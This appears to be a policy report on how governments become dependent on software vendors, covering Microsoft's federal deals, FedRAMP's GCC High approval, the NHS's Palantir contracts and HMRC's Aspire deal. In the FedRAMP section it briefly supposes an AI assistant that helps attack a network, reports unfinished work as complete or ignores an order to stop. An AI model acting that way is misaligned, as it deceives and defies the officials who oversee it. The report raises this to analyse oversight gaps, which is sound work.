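In late 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, opened a broad investigation of Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC's demand for information ran to hundreds of pages. A person familiar with the inquiry told ProPublica that one of the FTC's key interests was how Microsoft packages Office with security and cloud services, a practice that was also central to the White House Offer. Another said that the FTC saw the growth of Microsoft's federal business, despite the hacks, as a sign of its market power.

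The inquiry continued after the change of president. Fortune (2025) reported that FTC staff were still gathering information under the new chair, Andrew Ferguson. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the FTC had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Some of the FTC's questions were about the bundling of AI and security software into Windows and Office.

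By the middle of 2026, the FTC had not decided whether to sue. The topics disclosed to Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, did not include government contracts, so a lawsuit might leave out the White House Offer. Feiner also notes that the FTC has only two commissioners, both Republicans, who could end the inquiry quietly. Microsoft says it is cooperating and that its practices promote competition. Britain's competition regulator proposed in October 2026 to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, according to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* (2026). That status could allow the regulator to intervene in how Microsoft bundles its products.

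Five years after the offer, no competition authority has ruled on it. An agency worried about becoming dependent on an AI vendor can't count on a competition authority to intervene before its contract comes up for renewal.

### What agencies know about their own software

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how large these commitments can become. In April 2025 it ordered up to $4.65 billion of Microsoft software and services over five years from Dell, a reseller, according to the federal contract record republished by HigherGov, a contract-data company. VA received two bids, but the order was specifically for a "Microsoft Enterprise Agreement", so the bidders were competing to resell Microsoft's products rather than to replace them. VA committed $467 million at the start, nearly half of the $985 million it planned to spend on all software that fiscal year.

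The contract cannot be attributed to the White House Offer. A Microsoft representative offered VA free help with the upgrades in June 2022, but ProPublica does not report whether VA accepted. VA had also relied on Microsoft's products long before then.

VA would struggle to tell whether it was getting good value. In 2024 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department did not track how many of its most widely used licences were in use, or regularly compare that number with how many it had bought. The subcommittee's chairman, Tom Barrett, said at the hearing published in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Improving Software Licensing Management* (2025) that VA also could not explain what it had paid for individual products in a bundle. Without those prices, an agency can't compare the cost of its bundled security tools with that of a competitor's.

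Carol Harris, who directs GAO's work on information technology, told the hearing that vendors check customers' usage all the time and can charge for any excess, while VA has no data of its own to verify their figures. By March 2026, VA had agreed to all four of GAO's recent recommendations on software licences but had not fully carried out any of them (Harris, 2026, *Further Actions Needed to Address Software License Management Challenges*).

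Agencies can regain some bargaining power by keeping better records. VA reported saving about $65 million over three years by analysing one of its software licences. Across the government, agencies have reported about $4.6 billion in savings from better licence management since 2014.

Some licences also make it harder to change the supplier of a different product. Customers have complained since 2019, for example, that Microsoft's terms make running its software on another company's cloud much more expensive than running it on Azure. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Implement Updated Guidance for Managing Restrictive Licenses* (2024) examined the effect of such terms at six agencies, which CIO Dive reported were chosen at random. According to FedScoop's *GAO wants agencies to update cloud computing guidance to manage restrictive licensing*, the Justice Department, NASA, the Transportation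 Department and VA were among those affected, and they described higher costs or a narrower choice of cloud provider. GAO found that the agencies had neither complete guidance on restrictive licences nor anyone clearly responsible for dealing with them. It had earlier found similar gaps in the Defense Department's guidance.

Maintaining old systems also uses up money that an agency could spend on switching. By Harris's figures, VA's $5.9 billion technology budget for 2026 includes more than $3.9 billion for operating and maintaining existing systems and about $578 million for new development. VA would have to do much of that maintenance even if it could easily change suppliers. But if replacing a major system cost $500 million, that would use most of a year's development budget.

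The Pentagon has tried to gain bargaining power by buying in bulk. In May 2026 it announced a five-year, $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft products, which it expects to cut costs and standardise its systems. The agreement combines licences that the Pentagon had managed under separate contracts, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*. But because every military branch will use the same setup, the Pentagon may find it harder to try a rival's products in just one branch.

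### What carries over to AI assistants

In most of the AI deals, the vendor started from a very different position than Microsoft. Microsoft was extending products nearly every agency already used, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing with one another for new customers. An agency that gives up ChatGPT still has its email and word processor. Agencies had to renew their Microsoft agreements in 2022 anyway, and the main choice was between G3 and G5. Going back to G3 meant losing protection against hackers, which is harder for an official to defend than losing a chatbot.

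Agencies also don't need a consultant to install a chat window. A custom AI agent is much more like the G5 upgrade, especially if the vendor's staff helped build it. The dedicated engineers in xAI's deal could play much the same role as Microsoft's consultants.

The "take-out" strategy is a reason to be wary of relying on having several vendors. When AI assistants cost a dollar each, an agency could keep three and had no financial reason to choose between them. Once each one costs real money, a second assistant starts to look wasteful, as a second security product did in 2022. The agency might then cancel the assistant that made its threat to leave credible. Budget pressure could cause this even if no vendor encouraged it.

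Usage charges are another similarity. Microsoft expected to earn more from Azure as agencies used it more, and an AI vendor that charges per token earns more as staff come to rely on its model. When ProPublica compared the White House Offer with the AI deals, it cited GSA's own warning that AI costs "can grow quickly" without proper controls. An agency's bill can therefore rise substantially without a price increase that would prompt it to look for another vendor.

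Microsoft's Copilot is the closest match. GSA negotiated discounts on Microsoft 365, Copilot and Azure in a single agreement, and the free Copilot offer was for agencies on G5. An agency that accepted the free security upgrade in 2021 and kept paying for G5 would have qualified for free Copilot in 2025. Some agencies were already buying these products together. In April 2025 the Secret Service placed a one-year order worth up to $18 million for Microsoft licences, an Azure commitment and a Copilot add-on, according to HigherGov. If Copilot becomes a standard part of the Microsoft bundle, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to persuade agencies to pay for a second assistant. Trellix and Proofpoint were in the same position after 2021.

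## Has dependence on a supplier ever defeated a government security review?

Dependence on a supplier has probably defeated a security review at least once, in FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. Reviewers spent years asking Microsoft how the product protected that data and never got an answer they considered adequate. FedRAMP approved it in December 2024 anyway, largely because agencies were already using it.

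In March 2026, ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Microsoft disputes much of the account. The case is directly relevant to how dependence affects a government's demands, but not to whether low prices create dependence, because GCC High was not a promotional offer.

### The GCC High review

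FedRAMP's small team had a long backlog, so many agencies reviewed products themselves against its standards and started using them before FedRAMP had checked them. The Justice Department did this with GCC High. An assessor hired by Microsoft examined the product, and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department.

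FedRAMP received the application that April. The FedRAMP Marketplace, the government's public list of cloud services, already showed GCC High as "in process" because Justice had approved it. Other agencies took the department's decision as a sign that the product met federal standards.

The reviewers soon asked for data-flow diagrams. These trace data from server to server and mark where the system encrypts it, so a reviewer can tell whether someone who intercepted the data could read it. Microsoft said that producing them for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption happened. The reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail they wanted, and one reviewer said they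 "never got past Exchange."

In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had its support to hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. By October his staff had spent 480 hours reviewing GCC High, a more expensive Microsoft cloud that FedRAMP had not authorised, and had held 18 technical sessions with the company. Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the review and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation.

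### How the customer came to argue the vendor's side

Microsoft turned to its customers for help. John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, urged the Justice Department to "throw around our weight", according to a department official. In December 2023 the parties met at GSA's headquarters, where Rogers, by then Justice's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and across from Conrad. Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the department and the assessor. Two people who attended said that Rogers backed him and criticised FedRAMP's work.

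Justice had used GCC High for more than three years, and removing it would have been expensive and technically difficult. Rogers had approved the product, so without FedRAMP's endorsement she would probably have been blamed for a serious breach. The department also had an argument on the merits, because it considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. Rogers maintains that FedRAMP "improperly dismissed" the department's evaluations. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the GCC High decisions.

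In principle, a separate reviewer should be tougher than the customer, because the reviewer would not have to pay to switch suppliers. FedRAMP, which would have paid nothing to replace GCC High, withheld approval for three years. But the cost of switching gave the Justice Department a strong reason to lobby FedRAMP on Microsoft's behalf.

The defence industry added to the pressure. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's standards. Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing. It had advertised "FedRAMP High 'Equivalency'" based on completed audits while the final review was pending. As the review dragged on, some contractors worried that they were breaking the Pentagon's rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

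In the summer of 2024 FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High, but found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

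According to the same document, FedRAMP should approve the product because a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" it. The team preferred to authorise GCC High with conditions and keep some oversight. FedRAMP did so on 26 December 2024, attaching a report that listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. FedRAMP currently lists only four agency approvals for GCC High, so a vendor may become hard to refuse with only a few government customers, if one of them is as large as the Justice Department.

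### Was dependence the reason?

Microsoft says it supplied "comprehensive documentation" and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Bergin conceded that "we were maybe incompetent in how we drew drawings", but compared FedRAMP's requests to a "rock fetching exercise". In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft's public reply, vice president Lorimer (2026) called the review "comprehensive and exhaustive" and added that FedRAMP routinely authorises products with a list of remaining problems to fix. Microsoft also says that it has met FedRAMP's conditions and that it never received the second team's findings. When ProPublica read them to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

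The lack of a standard may explain some of the delay, but FedRAMP's staff said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. The second team didn't insist on diagrams and still ran into trouble. Microsoft may have found the request very hard to meet. It had built its cloud services partly on decades-old code, and people who worked on them said its own engineers had struggled to map how the services fitted together.

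The private assessors were another weak point, because Microsoft chose and paid them. A former reviewer said two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, says the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, but it did not answer questions about GCC High. Poor assessments might explain why the application reached FedRAMP with so much missing, but not why FedRAMP approved it after noticing the gaps.

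FedRAMP was also short of staff. It spent 480 hours on the review over three and a half years, which is about twelve weeks of work for one person. In a later article, ProPublica attributed the approval partly to FedRAMP's lack of resources to continue the review. A larger team could have examined more of the product, but it would still have had to decide what would happen to the agencies using it.

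Dependence was probably the main reason for the approval. The reviewers recorded this reason themselves, though it was unflattering. FedRAMP had also been willing to stop the review in October 2023, but approved the product 14 months later without resolving its main doubts. The change of director may have contributed too, since Waterman might have handled the application differently from Conrad regardless of what customers wanted.

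Agencies grew more dependent on GCC High during the review because they could use it before FedRAMP reached a decision. If FedRAMP had finished before Justice deployed the product, a refusal would have disrupted far less government work.

### When Microsoft gave way

The government was just as dependent on Microsoft in July 2023, when the company agreed to give customers more security logs for free. The change followed the same Chinese attack that prompted the White House's call to Conrad. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge credentials for email accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

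The State Department discovered the attack because it paid for G5, the expensive licence at the centre of the White House Offer. G5 included a log of access to individual mailboxes, and the department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything unusual in it. The Commerce Department and the British victims did not have that log. Microsoft switched it on for Commerce after the attack, but no earlier records had been collected, so the department could not fully establish what the hackers had done.

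CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had already identified several important logs that cost extra, according to Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023). The agency had worked with Microsoft for over a year before the company agreed to provide the logs free, according to a statement by CISA director Jen Easterly quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023). Microsoft announced the change on 19 July, eight days after it disclosed the attack.

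Customers on the standard tier would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log, according to Neowin's *Microsoft will give its enterprise customers access to more cloud security logs*. After a six-month pilot, CISA announced that every agency using Microsoft's audit product would get the expanded logs, regardless of its licence. Microsoft would also keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90.

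Microsoft's expansion of free logging was a real but partial concession. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* explains that premium customers kept longer storage, extra analysis and faster access to their data. CISA was recommending the premium service, which stored logs for a year. Agencies also need skilled staff to use the logs, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations had analysed the mailbox log in detail.

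The Board finished its report in March 2024, too late to have caused the change. It said that charging extra for such logs "should stop" and recommended that FedRAMP require cloud companies to provide them free. The Board did get Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had published a post giving a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft acknowledged to the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only the following March, after the Board repeatedly asked about it.

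### Why the logs and not the diagrams?

Scandal seems to have helped with the logs, but it was not enough on its own. The SolarWinds attack and the 2023 email attack both happened during the GCC High review, and FedRAMP still did not get its diagrams. The need for free logs was much clearer after the email attack than the need for diagrams, because State had the log and caught the hackers, while Commerce had neither the log nor a full account of what it had lost. FedRAMP's complaint about GCC High, by contrast, was technical and mostly confidential until ProPublica published it. CISA's year of negotiation probably mattered too, and Microsoft credited its work with CISA and with customers for the decision to provide free logs.

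The logs were also easier for Microsoft to provide because they already existed as a paid feature. Microsoft mainly had to give up some revenue, and it kept other features to sell. The diagrams would have required Microsoft to map a complicated system and might have revealed flaws that were expensive to fix. One reviewer told Justice that each time FedRAMP had managed to see inside a "black box", it had "uncovered an issue".

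Both demands were fairly specific. CISA had identified particular logs, and FedRAMP had narrowed its request for diagrams to a single email service. But an agency could easily check whether it had received a log, whereas Microsoft and FedRAMP never agreed on what counted as an adequate diagram.

The biggest difference may have been what the customers stood to gain or lose. Every agency benefited from free logs, and none had to stop using Microsoft to get them. FedRAMP could enforce its demand for diagrams only by withholding an approval that its colleagues needed. A government that depends on a supplier may therefore find it easier to get a product improved while its agencies keep using it than to enforce a demand by threatening to withdraw it. That would be a serious weakness if an AI model developed a fault bad enough to justify withdrawal.

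A later case supports the view that publicity matters. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China, supervised by American "digital escorts", to help maintain Pentagon computer systems. Microsoft then announced that it would stop using China-based engineers for Pentagon work. The Pentagon sent a formal letter of concern and opened an investigation (Dudley, 2025, *Pentagon Warns Microsoft*).

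If senior Pentagon officials did not know about the arrangement, dependence can't explain why the Pentagon had not objected earlier. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts in a security plan that the government approved. ProPublica found the reference two-thirds of the way through a 125-page document. Justice Department officials also learned from ProPublica that Microsoft had used China-based engineers on GCC High. The department's rules barred foreigners from maintaining its systems without a waiver. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, but acknowledges that its written security plan for the department did not mention them.

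### What FedRAMP checks in an AI service

FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle federal information, including ChatGPT and Gemini. It would probably not cover a copy of Llama that an agency runs itself solely for its own work.

In August 2025 FedRAMP began to fast-track AI assistants for everyday government use (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a product had to offer features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate and be ready for authorisation within two months. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The criteria did not cover how the model behaved.

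The fast track uses FedRAMP 20x, a newer process that relies more on measurable security outcomes than on long written descriptions. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include who can access a system, whether the provider reviews its logs, how it responds to incidents and whether it can recover from them. These checks are useful for AI because an intruder who breaks into an assistant might also reach the agency files connected to it. The provider must also test changes to its service.

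But those checks do not show whether an assistant will help someone attack a network, report unfinished work as complete or ignore an official's instruction to stop. A new model could pass them all and still behave worse than the old one. An agency that wants to test for such behaviour needs the right to do so from another source, such as its contract.

By November 2026, several of the OneGov products had some form of FedRAMP 20x certification. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported that Perplexity was the first company certified under the full new rules at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. ChatGPT had a pilot certification at the same level, and Gemini had one at the level below. Anthropic had started the process.

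As with GCC High, the government offered ChatGPT to agencies before the security review was finished. When GSA announced the one-dollar deal in August 2025, OpenAI was still planning to complete the lowest level of 20x authorisation by early November. It reached the moderate level in April 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), about eight months after the deal. GCC High took nearly five years, so agencies had much less time to become dependent on ChatGPT before FedRAMP made its decision. Faster reviews help as long as FedRAMP is still willing to refuse a product.

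GSA now describes a narrower role for FedRAMP than the White House did in 2024. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, said FedRAMP "must be an expert program that can analyze and validate the security ..." of vendors. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. Agencies, too, often lack the staff for a thorough review.

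Agencies may also find it harder to ask vendors for more information. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) forbids them to require information from a certified service beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. The rule can spare vendors from answering the same security questions for every agency. Read literally, though, it could also prevent an official from demanding the results of a vendor's safety tests without senior approval.

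FedRAMP can still be strict about simple things. In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) tested whether certified providers answered its emails. Providers of 652 products replied, and FedRAMP threatened to revoke the certification of the ten that did not. Its 2026 rules also set deadlines as short as 15 minutes for reporting some security incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). These demands are much easier to check than the security of a large cloud system, and agencies have little reason to lobby against them.

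The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older authorisations, giving priority to especially widely used or sensitive services, and hold special expert reviews in high-impact cases. Agencies would also find these services the hardest to give up, so FedRAMP would need a way to keep agencies working if one failed its review.

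## What do UK government IT contracts show?

In March 2020 Palantir, an American data-analytics company, agreed to help England's National Health Service (NHS) run a new store of Covid-19 data for £1. This is the closest British parallel to the one-dollar AI deals, and more than six years have passed since, so we can see what followed. Palantir now runs a much larger NHS data system under a contract worth up to £330 million, and in November 2026 ministers decided to keep it until 2029.

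### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir was talking to NHS leaders before the pandemic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that David Prior, then chair of NHS England, went to a Palantir demonstration in San Francisco in January 2020 with five NHS experts. Two months later the Covid data store was running on Foundry, Palantir's software for combining and analysing data.

The NHS paid Palantir £1 for a three-month trial, according to Tech Monitor. It ordered the trial through G-Cloud, a government catalogue of cloud services that works much like GSA's Schedule, reportedly without a competitive tender. Palantir's normal prices were much higher. In its price list for the same catalogue, Palantir (2019) charged £158,500 for a single support engineer for six months.

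The early terms were generous to the suppliers in other ways. According to openDemocracy, a news organisation, the original contracts gave Palantir and the British AI company Faculty intellectual property rights and let them train their models on NHS data. Government lawyers said a later amendment had corrected this in Faculty's contract, but it was unclear whether Palantir's had changed too. The government released the contracts in June 2020, hours before openDemocracy and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, were due to go to court to obtain them.

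Palantir's first paid contract began on 12 June, the day after the trial ended. Digital Health's *NHS signs new four-month contract with private tech firm Palantir* (2020) reported that it was a "direct award", meaning that no other company could bid. The official notice, republished in Tussell's *Provision of data management platform services* (2020), listed the price as £908,000. The notice was published on 26 November, eight weeks after the contract ended.

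A two-year contract worth up to £23.5 million followed in December, again without a published tender. After Foxglove and openDemocracy challenged it in court, the government promised not to extend the work beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public, according to Digital Health's *Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’* (2021).

| Period | Value | How Palantir won the work |
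|---|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | £1 | Trial, reportedly without competition |
| June to September 2020 | £908,000 | Direct award |
| December 2020 to December 2022, later extended to June 2023 | Up to £23.5m for the first two years | G-Cloud order, no published tender |
| June 2023 to June 2024 | £24.9m | Order under an existing framework, to cover the move to a new platform |
| March 2024 to March 2027, now extended to 2029 | Up to £330m if it ran for seven years | Open tender |

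The rising price is weak evidence of lock-in because the work grew too. The first contract covered three months of an emergency project, while the latest can serve up to 240 NHS organisations. NHS England also pays for the platform as it uses it and has not committed to spending the £330 million. No one can say how much of the increase came from lock-in without knowing what a rival would have charged for the same work.

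The lack of competition is more revealing. NHS staff built their work around Foundry for three years, during which no other company could openly compete to replace it. By the time the NHS held a proper tender, Palantir knew the NHS's data and had working products to show.

The 2023 transition contract shows how much the NHS had come to rely on those products. NHS England paid Palantir £24.9 million for 12 months so that it could move safely from Foundry to whichever supplier won the tender, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's contract register. That was about twice the yearly maximum under the 2020 contract. Much of the money presumably paid for running existing services, so the figure does not measure the cost of switching. Palantir won the tender, and the NHS moved to a new system that was also built on Foundry.

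### Better terms for a more dependent customer

The new system, the Federated Data Platform, connects records that hospitals and regional health bodies hold in different formats, so a hospital planning an operation can see the waiting list, staff rota and free theatres together. NHS England advertised the tender in January 2023 and signed with Palantir that November. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that some critics question whether the process was fair. NHS England replies in its *Contract explainer* that many assessors scored the bids against clear criteria.

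The NHS got far stronger rights in 2023 than it had in 2020, although it had become more dependent on Palantir by then. Palantir is not allowed to use NHS data to develop its own products, including by training an AI model. NHS England owns the data model it commissioned and the products its own staff build. It can also take control of the service in an extreme event.

The audit schedule of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* also gives the NHS broad rights. The NHS or its auditors can inspect Palantir's system, interview its staff and read records from the system's design and testing. They normally have to give 15 working days' notice and can audit no more than twice a year. That limit does not apply to checks on security or data protection, or when the NHS has reasonable grounds to think Palantir has broken the contract. Palantir pays for the audit if it uncovers a serious breach.

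This fits poorly with the claim that dependence weakens a government's demands. Timing probably explains much of it, because a supplier that refuses the customer's terms during a tender risks losing the whole contract, even if it already does the work. The lawsuits had also made the use of NHS data a public issue, so ministers would have found it hard to sign another contract like the first.

The rights have limits that matter for AI. If an audit finds a breach, the NHS can make Palantir correct it, but it can only enforce what Palantir has already agreed to do. To demand anything new, it must negotiate a change to the contract. NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) also requires three months' notice of most new software, but exempts updates to cloud services such as Foundry. An AI contract with the same exemption would let a vendor replace the model without notice.

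### Why ministers kept Palantir until 2029

The contract's terms made it easy for NHS England to leave. The contract would have ended in March 2027 unless NHS England gave at least 90 days' notice that it wanted to extend. NHS England would have owed Palantir no termination payment, only any unpaid bills and the cost of any assets it took over.

The contract also had detailed exit rights, which are terms that let a buyer leave with its data, at a known cost and with time to move. Palantir had to write an exit plan within three months of signing, with a separate plan for an emergency. It had to document how the system worked in enough detail for another company to take over, and give potential rivals enough information that they would "not be disadvantaged" in a later tender.

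Political pressure to use these rights grew through 2026. In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to let the contract end and either build a replacement or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). A second committee of MPs also recommended against extending it. Palantir's UK executive vice-chair, Louis Mosley, had already warned that ending the contract would "harm patient care" (Digital Health, *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract*, 2026).

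In early November the Financial Times reported that a government review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026), who works for Foxglove, called this "nonsense" and pointed out that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. On 16 November James Frith, a health minister, told MPs that the contract would continue for two more years. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination".

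Both sides therefore expected to need Palantir for up to two more years. Letting the contract end would have committed the government to using that time to leave, but under the extension it can still change its mind. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

The government had also left it too late to have a replacement ready by the contract's first end date. It expects the next tender to take 18 months, so it would have had to start by September 2025 to finish the tender before that date. The new supplier would then have needed time to move the data and retrain staff. The review of the contract was still under way in June 2026.

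The new timetable is not much better. The government plans to start the tender in the second half of 2027, so it should finish between early and mid-2029. An extension of exactly two years would end in March 2029. Unless the tender starts promptly and goes smoothly, the NHS will need Palantir's transitional support or another extension.

NHS England says that it avoids lock-in through short terms, data export and its own trained staff. These measures probably make leaving easier, but they did not let ministers leave when the first term ended. Shabad, writing in the health-management magazine HSJ, criticised the lack of a tested exit plan. A test might have shown much earlier that four months was not enough time to leave.

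The government is at least partly locked in to Palantir, because it has announced a new tender while saying it cannot leave yet. Frith also said that the NHS "must avoid over-dependence". Ministers may have kept Palantir partly because they thought the platform worked well. NHS England says the platform improves services, although Hegarty reports that NHS England has admitted being unable to show "cause and effect". The £1 trial began the relationship, but the years without competition and the platform's spread through the NHS probably did more to tie the NHS to Palantir.

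The evidence that the NHS has lost control over how Palantir behaves is much weaker. Powell's list of the main concerns about the platform includes lock-in, public trust and weak evidence of benefits, but not Palantir refusing an audit or a change. The NHS has lost the ability to leave quickly, which would matter if an audit found a problem that Palantir could not or would not fix.

### Aspire and the loss of expertise

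HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2004 it handed most of its technology to a group of suppliers led by Capgemini, a French IT company, under a ten-year contract called Aspire. The deal covered the main tax systems, data centres, desktop computers, phones and printing. By 2014 it made up 84% of HMRC's technology spending, according to Agbonlahor (2014).

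HMRC's Aspire contract cost far more than expected, although it was not a cheap introductory offer. The original estimate for the ten years was £3 billion to £5 billion (The Register, 2014). The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) found that HMRC had paid £7.9 billion, adjusted for inflation, including £1.2 billion in profit for the suppliers. HMRC also extended the contract by three years, which was expected to take the total to £10.4 billion by 2017. Some of the increase may reflect extra work, since HMRC was merging two departments at the time.

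HMRC's IT service improved. The average employee lost more than 45 hours to technology failures in 2007–08, but about six and a half in 2013–14. After 2008, HMRC carried out 95% of its projects without a serious incident. Its main problem therefore seems to have been high prices rather than poor quality.

HMRC lost some of its ability to challenge its suppliers. The auditors criticised a "lack of challenge" when HMRC set objectives and renegotiated the contract. Amyas Morse, who led the National Audit Office, said a client must keep enough independent expertise to question what its supplier tells it. HMRC had recognised this partway through the contract and was trying to rebuild its skills.

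The same loss could weaken a safety demand. An agency that has handed its technical work to a vendor may not know which tests to ask for, or whether a vendor is telling the truth when it says a change is impossible. The Aspire auditors examined cost and commercial management, so their findings do not show that this happened with safety.

Leaving the Aspire contract was expensive and risky for HMRC. In January 2015 the Public Accounts Committee's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published* (2015) called HMRC "overly complacent" about the scale of the change. The MPs wanted better value but also worried that splitting the work among many suppliers could disrupt tax collection, a fear that benefits the existing supplier even if it never mentions the risk.

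HMRC's plans to replace its Aspire IT contract give a rare estimate of the cost of switching. Accountancy Age's *HMRC lacks ‘the capability’ to deal with Aspire switchover, NAO finds* (2016) reported that the replacement programme had a budget of £700 million and would save about £200 million a year, so it would pay for itself in three and a half years. A minister who expected to serve two years would have seen most of the cost and little of the benefit. The £700 million may have included improvements that HMRC wanted anyway, so it is an upper estimate of the switching cost.

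### Horizon and a fault that everyone knew about

The Post Office's Horizon system shows how long a public body can depend on a supplier after a disaster. The Japanese company Fujitsu runs Horizon, the accounting system for post office branches. From 1999 to 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could make money falsely appear to be missing.

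The Post Office still needed Horizon because thousands of branches used it every day to take payments and balance their accounts. The Post Office tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud but gave up, and its plans for a replacement ran late. It extended Fujitsu's contract several times, and Fujitsu was still running Horizon more than five years after the judgment.

This is strong evidence of lock-in, because the Post Office had an unusually good reason to leave. It is weaker evidence that lock-in stopped the Post Office from demanding repairs. The High Court found that the version of Horizon in use by 2019 was much more reliable than the original, so Fujitsu had improved it. The Post Office had also spent years defending Horizon against the people it was prosecuting, so it was unlikely to press Fujitsu to investigate the system's faults.

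The victims of Horizon's errors had no say in whether the Post Office kept it. If an AI system wrongly flagged people for benefit fraud, an agency might similarly find it easier to defend the system than to stop using it.

### Cloud services

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, has the best evidence on how often customers switch providers. In July 2025 it finished an investigation of cloud services, the rented computing that most government software now runs on. It found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of British customers' spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year.

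Some of those customers must have stayed because they were happy. But the CMA also found that fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds made leaving hard. It concluded that Microsoft's licence terms harmed competition by making some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds, much as American agencies had told GAO.

The CMA's report recommended considering both companies for strategic market status, and in October 2026 the regulator proposed it for Microsoft's business software. The powers that come with this status can help customers who are too locked in to bargain for themselves, but they are meant to protect competition rather than to make products safe.

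In its June 2026 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated the state's reliance on a few American companies, including Microsoft and AWS, as a question of control as well as cost. The MPs warned that plans to modernise public services could be "at the mercy" of foreign actors. They were mainly worried that a supplier, or its government, might withdraw a service or change its terms. This has not happened, and the committee did not think lock-in was inevitable.

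Buying AI models through a cloud service can make it easier to change models but harder to change cloud providers. AWS sells models from several developers, so a department that uses Claude through AWS could try another model there without changing supplier or moving its data. If it wanted to leave AWS, it would face all the obstacles the CMA described.

### Agreements with AI companies

Britain has signed broad statements of cooperation with AI companies rather than buying their tools for the whole civil service at £1 a department. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Google Cloud also made an agreement with the government in July, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in December.

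These agreements mostly offer help and access. Google Cloud said it would help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its models. Ministers presented the Google Cloud agreement as a way to escape old "ball and chain" contracts with other suppliers. But training from one company can create habits that favour its products.

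The memorandums are not legally binding. They do not commit the government to buy anything, so they make it much less dependent on the companies than using a product would. They do not commit the companies to much either. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on the risks their systems pose, but the government could not sue if either stopped.

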